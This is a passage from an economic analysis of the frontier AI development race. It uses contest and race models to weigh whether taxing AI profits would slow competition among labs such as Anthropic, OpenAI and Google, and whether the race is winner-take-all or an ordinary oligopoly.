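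### Profit as the aim

Frontier developers have goals besides profit, and some have built these into their legal structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a share that gives them no claim on profits.

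This structure makes it easier for Anthropic to give up profit for safety, but also to keep racing when investors would prefer to stop. Mowshowitz doubted that the structure would favor safety. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it.

A developer might also race because it fears that a less careful rival will win. No tax reduces that fear, so spending would fall by a smaller percentage than the prize, as it would if the developer had a taste for winning.

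The result could be very different if money is scarce. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams care only about winning but cannot spend more than they expect to earn, so a 50% tax cuts the best team's spending by two thirds in the example above. The size of the effect therefore depends on whether a company has to keep persuading investors to fund it. A company with $100 billion in the bank and founders who control the shareholder vote could ignore a tax for years, but one that needed new money every few months could not.

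A tax can still affect founders who have promised to give their wealth away. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity. If a tax halves the value of that equity, it also halves what they can donate. Founders who want money for charity should therefore respond much like founders who want it for themselves, unless they think the government will spend the tax revenue as well as their charities would.

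Governments have reasons to want a company from their own country to win. Naudé and Dimitri noted that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government with a similar aim might tax the prize but subsidize the research, which could leave its companies racing as hard as before.

Developers have also said they would prefer a slower race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange to motivate their model. In the model, when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if its rival does, so the firms face a coordination problem.

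Such statements are easy to make as long as nobody expects the condition to be met, but they fit what Anthropic has told its investors. In October, the company warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

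An agreement on speed would do more for companies with these preferences than a flat tax, because they learn nothing from the tax about what their rivals are doing. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, it does not slow the race.

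### Rivals under one tax authority

The three leading developers are all American, so a US tax could apply to all three, but it would not apply to the profits that Chinese developers make outside the United States. Chinese models handled more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row up to the start of November 2026. Chinese companies receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, although this is less than 4% of those businesses' total spending on models.

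The table shows how an untaxed rival changes the result when two American labs and one foreign lab compete in a lottery contest for $100 billion. In one case the foreign lab is as efficient as the American labs, and in the other it has to spend twice as much for the same progress. Total research is in billions of dollars at the American labs' costs.

| Foreign lab's costs | 50% tax on | Total research | Foreign lab's chance of winning |
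|---|---|---|---|
| Same as American labs | Nobody | 66.7 | 33% |
| Same as American labs | American labs only | 40 | 60% |
| Same as American labs | All three | 33.3 | 33% |
| Twice as high | Nobody | 50 | None |
| Twice as high | American labs only | 33.3 | 33% |
| Twice as high | All three | 25 | None |

The American tax slows the race in both cases, though by less than a tax on everyone. It also makes the foreign lab much more likely to win. A less efficient foreign lab that would not have competed without the tax now has the same chance of winning as each of the others. If the foreign lab were also less careful, the tax could make a catastrophe more likely even though it slowed the race.

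A tax on sales to American customers would treat all three labs alike in that market. But customers can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer, so there may be little revenue to tax.

Naudé and Dimitri recognized that taxing AI would eventually require global coordination, but thought the need was perhaps not yet acute because only a handful of countries did most of the advanced research. Having so few countries makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but one is still needed, because with two large countries in the race, either could gain by leaving its own companies untaxed.

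### The case that the race is close to winner-take-all

Today's shared market and the record of short leads may be poor guides to what happens once AI does most AI research. A lab whose systems are slightly better at research would improve them faster, and the improved systems would widen its lead. Every change of leader so far has happened while the speed of progress still depended heavily on human researchers.

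The leader could also keep its best research system to itself. Rivals could not then catch up by copying it, because they can distill a model only if they can use it. The leader would sell weaker models to customers while its private lead grew.

Money could reinforce the lead. Pejic argues that access to capital is a major advantage in frontier AI because cash often translates directly into better models. Anthropic can now raise money from the public, while OpenAI's large losses would make it hard to sell stock at a good price. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing. Customers already concentrate their spending on the best models, even though others cost less than a fifth as much.

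A single prize would also explain how much these companies are prepared to commit. Contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars are hard to justify if the reward is only a few months of leadership in a market where prices are falling.

### The case that it is an ordinary oligopoly

An oligopoly is a market with a few large sellers, such as aircraft manufacturing or mobile phone service. The sellers compete hard, but coming second does not ruin them. OpenAI still has annualized revenue of about $50 billion after losing first place. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got the same score in Parekh's comparison in late November.

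A developer can lose its lead after one weak product. OpenAI's growth stalled after customers responded poorly to GPT-6.2, and Google's Neon began to gain users within days of its release. Customers can switch easily because many pay only for what they use. Such payments made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Open models, whose average price fell by about two thirds in a year, put further pressure on prices.

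The leading labs also buy from many of the same suppliers and invest in one another. Amazon sells its own models but has committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic equity, according to inter.capital. An investor in several competitors has little reason to let one of them put the others out of business.

Automated research would not necessarily change this, since several labs might achieve it at about the same time. Research also has diminishing returns. In Gan's scenario, a lab that cuts the share of its computing devoted to capability research from 50% to 25% finishes only four months later, in about 22 months instead of 18. Large contracts are also normal in industries with high fixed costs. Airlines, for example, order hundreds of aircraft without expecting to drive every competitor out of business.

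### How much the disagreement matters

The main difference between the two cases is what a company could do with a lead of a few months. The evidence from 2026 supports the oligopoly account of sales. It doesn't show whether such a lead would become permanent after research is automated, because no one has yet observed what happens then.

Companies have to choose their spending before they know whether a lead will last, and even a modest chance of a permanent lead could dominate their decisions. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that winning will bring a lasting advantage worth $5 trillion, and an 80% chance that it will bring a temporary one worth $100 billion. The expected prize is $1.08 trillion, and 93% of it comes from the lasting advantage. The lab would race almost as if the prize were certain to be worth $1 trillion, even though it believes the industry will probably remain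 an oligopoly.

This also affects which profits a tax needs to reach. A 50% tax on winnings above $1 trillion would take nothing from a company with a temporary lead, but it would still reduce the lab's expected prize by 37%, to $680 billion.

### Which model fits which part of the competition

Models of repeated races best describe the sale of successive AI systems to customers. To fit the industry, they need to include a substantial reward for second place and imitators who shorten each lead whether or not challengers slow down.

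The lottery contest and the random-discovery race fit the development of a single new system better than the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins. OpenAI lost far more money than Anthropic in the third quarter, yet its latest model disappointed customers. If spending more does not reliably win the race, taxing the strongest company is less likely to speed it up by making it more even. Developers' costs include both long commitments and continuing payments, so the effect of a tax should lie between the effects in Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's.

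Frontier AI development resembles a contest with a very high entry cost that the current leaders have already paid. Economic models with free entry are more useful for describing the companies just behind the leaders, which can build good AI models but cannot charge much for them.

The competition to automate AI research most resembles a multi-stage race with a shared danger. Companies can partly see one another's progress, and each expects that it would suffer if any of them caused a catastrophe. The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh capture that danger best, but they leave out how companies raise money and why some would race without a financial prize. Naudé and Dimitri's model includes the desire to win and limits on financing, but it does not have multiple stages.
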